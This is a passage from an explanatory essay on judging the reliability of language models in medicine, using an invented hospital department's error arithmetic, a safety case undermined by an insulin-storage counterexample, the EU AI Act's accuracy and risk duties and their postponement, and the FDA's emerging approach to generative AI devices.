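Narrowing the task is a form of safe design. In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a tool from the company DeepHealth that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The tool uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Testers can compare its marks with radiologists' marks and count the misses and false alarms, which is much harder to do with free-form advice.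 But even a model with a narrow output can receive unfamiliar inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, which can change the images enough to affect a model's results.

Automatic checks work only for errors that someone can define in advance, but fatigue doesn't affect them. Suppose that 30% of the severe errors in the invented department are overdoses, and a program blocks every one. After the update, which the department didn't know about, 280 of the 400 errors then reach the reviewers. Even if the reviewers catch only 20% of those, 224 reach patients, so with the program in place the model remains better than the unaided staff.

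Staged release limits how many people a failure can reach. If the department had first tried the update on 5% of its cases for a year, 16 errors would have reached patients instead of 320. A small trial exposes common failures much better than rare ones, since by the rule of three, 500 cases without a failure exclude only rates above 0.6%. Staff also need to keep handling the other cases themselves so they can take over if the trial goes badly.

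Incident reports can mislead, even though they are meant to reveal what the other safeguards miss. Suppose the department's reviewers become complacent, and their catch rate falls from 80% to 20%. The errors they report fall from 160 a year to 40, which makes the model look much better, while the errors that reach patients rise from 40 to 160. To tell whether the model has improved or the reviewers have become worse, the department needs evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers, such as planted errors or a second opinion on a random sample of cases. Systems that act without review generate even fewer reports, which is one reason to follow the agent reliability study's advice and hold those systems to a higher standard.

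### How a commonsense failure enters a safety case

All these calculations rest on assumptions, which a safety case records so that other people can challenge them. It consists of a claim about a system in a particular use, the evidence for the claim, and an argument linking the two. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases to justify operating dangerous equipment.

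Suppose the invented department wants its model to renew prescriptions. It claims that, with pharmacists reviewing the renewals, no more than 200 severe errors a year will reach patients:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Argument linking them |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes severe errors in at most 2.5% of cases | Specialists marked its answers to 5,000 recent requests | Next year's requests will resemble these |
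| Pharmacists catch at least 20% of the errors | They caught more than that in a test with planted errors | The model's real errors are no harder to spot |
| Both rates will hold all year | The supplier has agreed not to change the model | Nothing else that affects its answers will change |

Then the model renews a three-month supply of insulin for a man whose notes mention that he lives in a van without a fridge. Unopened insulin has to stay cold, so most of the supply will spoil. The dose is correct, and the first pharmacist approves the renewal.

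One such error is compatible with a failure rate of 2.5%, but it is a counterexample to the linking arguments. The 5,000 requests may have included hardly anyone with an unusual home, and the planted errors may all have been wrong doses, which a pharmacist is trained to notice. The department now has to find out how far the failure extends. It can run paired tests, with and without a mention of a fridge in the notes, then try other drugs and other constraints, such as eyesight too poor to read a syringe.

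If the model misses only constraints involving fridges, a question about storage on the request form may solve the problem. But if it misses 40% of all such practical constraints, and 3% of requests involve one, it adds 120 errors a year, of which 96 get past the pharmacists. The total could then reach 296, almost eliminating the model's advantage over the unaided staff, unless the staff also miss many of these constraints. The department could exclude patients with such constraints if it can identify them, add a check, or withdraw the claim.

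Lists of strange mistakes, like those Marcus and Davis collect, are useful here because each mistake may reveal a false assumption in a safety case, though the lists don't give a failure rate. The people who write a safety case usually want approval, so someone else should look for counterexamples.

### What European law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act imposes its main safety duties on high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, sorting job applications and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", perform consistently throughout their life, and come with instructions that state how accurate they are. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which may require backup or fail-safe plans.

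Article 15 sets no maximum failure rate. The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, leaves that limit to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider must test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, which makes it harder to lower the standard after a bad result. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". VDE explains that the provider makes this judgement and may not sell the system if it finds the risk unacceptable.

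*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects acceptable risk with the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires people to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. This is stricter than only requiring a system to do better than the alternative. The invented model makes fewer severe errors than the staff even without a program that blocks overdoses, but if such a program is cheap, the provider could hardly justify leaving it out.

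None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review confirms the new dates. The core wording of Article 15 is unchanged in the updated version on artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 15*).

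Two other parts of the July law weaken or may weaken the duties. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing the underlying language model would presumably count as a significant change, so a company might keep an older, less reliable model to avoid the duties. The Commission must also specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit Articles 9 to 15 because a product's own safety law protects people equally well, so Article 15 may never apply in full to some medical devices.

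### The American position on medical devices

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but as of September 2026 none that uses generative AI, the category that includes language models, according to MedTech Dive. DeepHealth's X-ray tool relies on a foundation model but only marks images. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the designation for software that drafts whole radiology reports. The designation can speed up the agency's review but does not permit sale.

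Many language model tools in medicine need no authorisation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's guidance on software that advises clinicians, updated in January 2026, considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it. MedTech Dive reports that consumer chatbots fall outside the agency's oversight altogether. Regulation is therefore weakest for people who ask chatbots for health advice, who usually have no clinician to catch a mistake.

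In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which raised the idea of assessing generative devices much as examiners assess physicians. The FDA described the paper as neither draft guidance nor a change of policy. Comments closed on 19 October. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported hundreds of submissions, and the agency had yet to develop its policy.

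The proposals in the FDA's discussion paper address several of the problems in the invented department. The FDA would grade risk by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA discusses testing representative samples but accepts that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. It proposes that a device instead pass benchmarks and then a clinical confirmation stage.

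An examination tests only a small part of medicine, and if Melanie Mitchell is right, a language model's success on that part is a poor guide to how it would do on the rest. This weakens the comparison with physicians. The clinical stage could partly compensate if it involves real users, since Bean and colleagues found simulated patients a poor substitute.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This suits a device that changes after approval, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists many possible changes, including new prompts, guardrails and underlying models. The trade is good for frequent, visible and reversible errors, but bad for errors that nobody reports. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring but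 told MedTech Dive that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

### Failures that nobody has thought of

The most serious objection to this approach is that the worst failures may be ones nobody has imagined. Nobody can estimate the rate, severity or chance of detection of such a failure, so the calculation leaves it out. This amounts to giving it a value of zero, which critics are sure is wrong. Article 9 has a similar gap, since it starts with the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" and adds others only as monitoring reveals them. If language models fail in ways that people do not expect, a precise-looking total such as 160 could give false reassurance.

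Estimating a failure rate doesn't require a list of possible failures. When specialists mark a random sample of real cases, they count every error they notice, whether or not anyone foresaw that kind of error. The 5,000 prescription requests would have included patients without fridges in about the right proportion, if next year's patients resembled last year's. Random sampling can't catch failures that are too rare to appear in the sample, that begin after the sample ends, or that the specialists overlook.

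For unforeseen failures, the department can ask how bad one would have to be to reverse the decision. The model with plausible errors lets 160 severe errors through a year, 140 fewer than the unaided staff make. If an unforeseen failure struck once in ten years, it would have to cause more than 1,400 severe errors to cancel that benefit. To reach that number at 10,000 cases a year, every case would have to go badly wrong for 51 days before anyone stopped the model. That is hard to believe in a department where doctors see their patients again. Nobody knows how often such failures happen, but the department can repeat the calculation for a higher rate. At one failure a year, the limit falls to 140 errors, or five days.

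A failure that goes unnoticed is harder to dismiss. Suppose the model harms every patient with one uncommon condition, 100 people a year, and nobody notices for ten years. The 1,000 injuries are still fewer than 1,400, so the total favours the model, but patients with that condition would have been far safer with the staff. A department that cares how harm is distributed has to look for such groups separately, and it may reasonably reject a model that helps most patients but harms a few.

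The reply is strongest when the system handles few enough cases to limit the damage, someone will notice a disaster quickly, and staff can take over. It is much weaker when thousands of hospitals install the same update on the same day. It fails for a system that advises on the use of nuclear weapons, because a single error could do more harm than all its correct answers had prevented.
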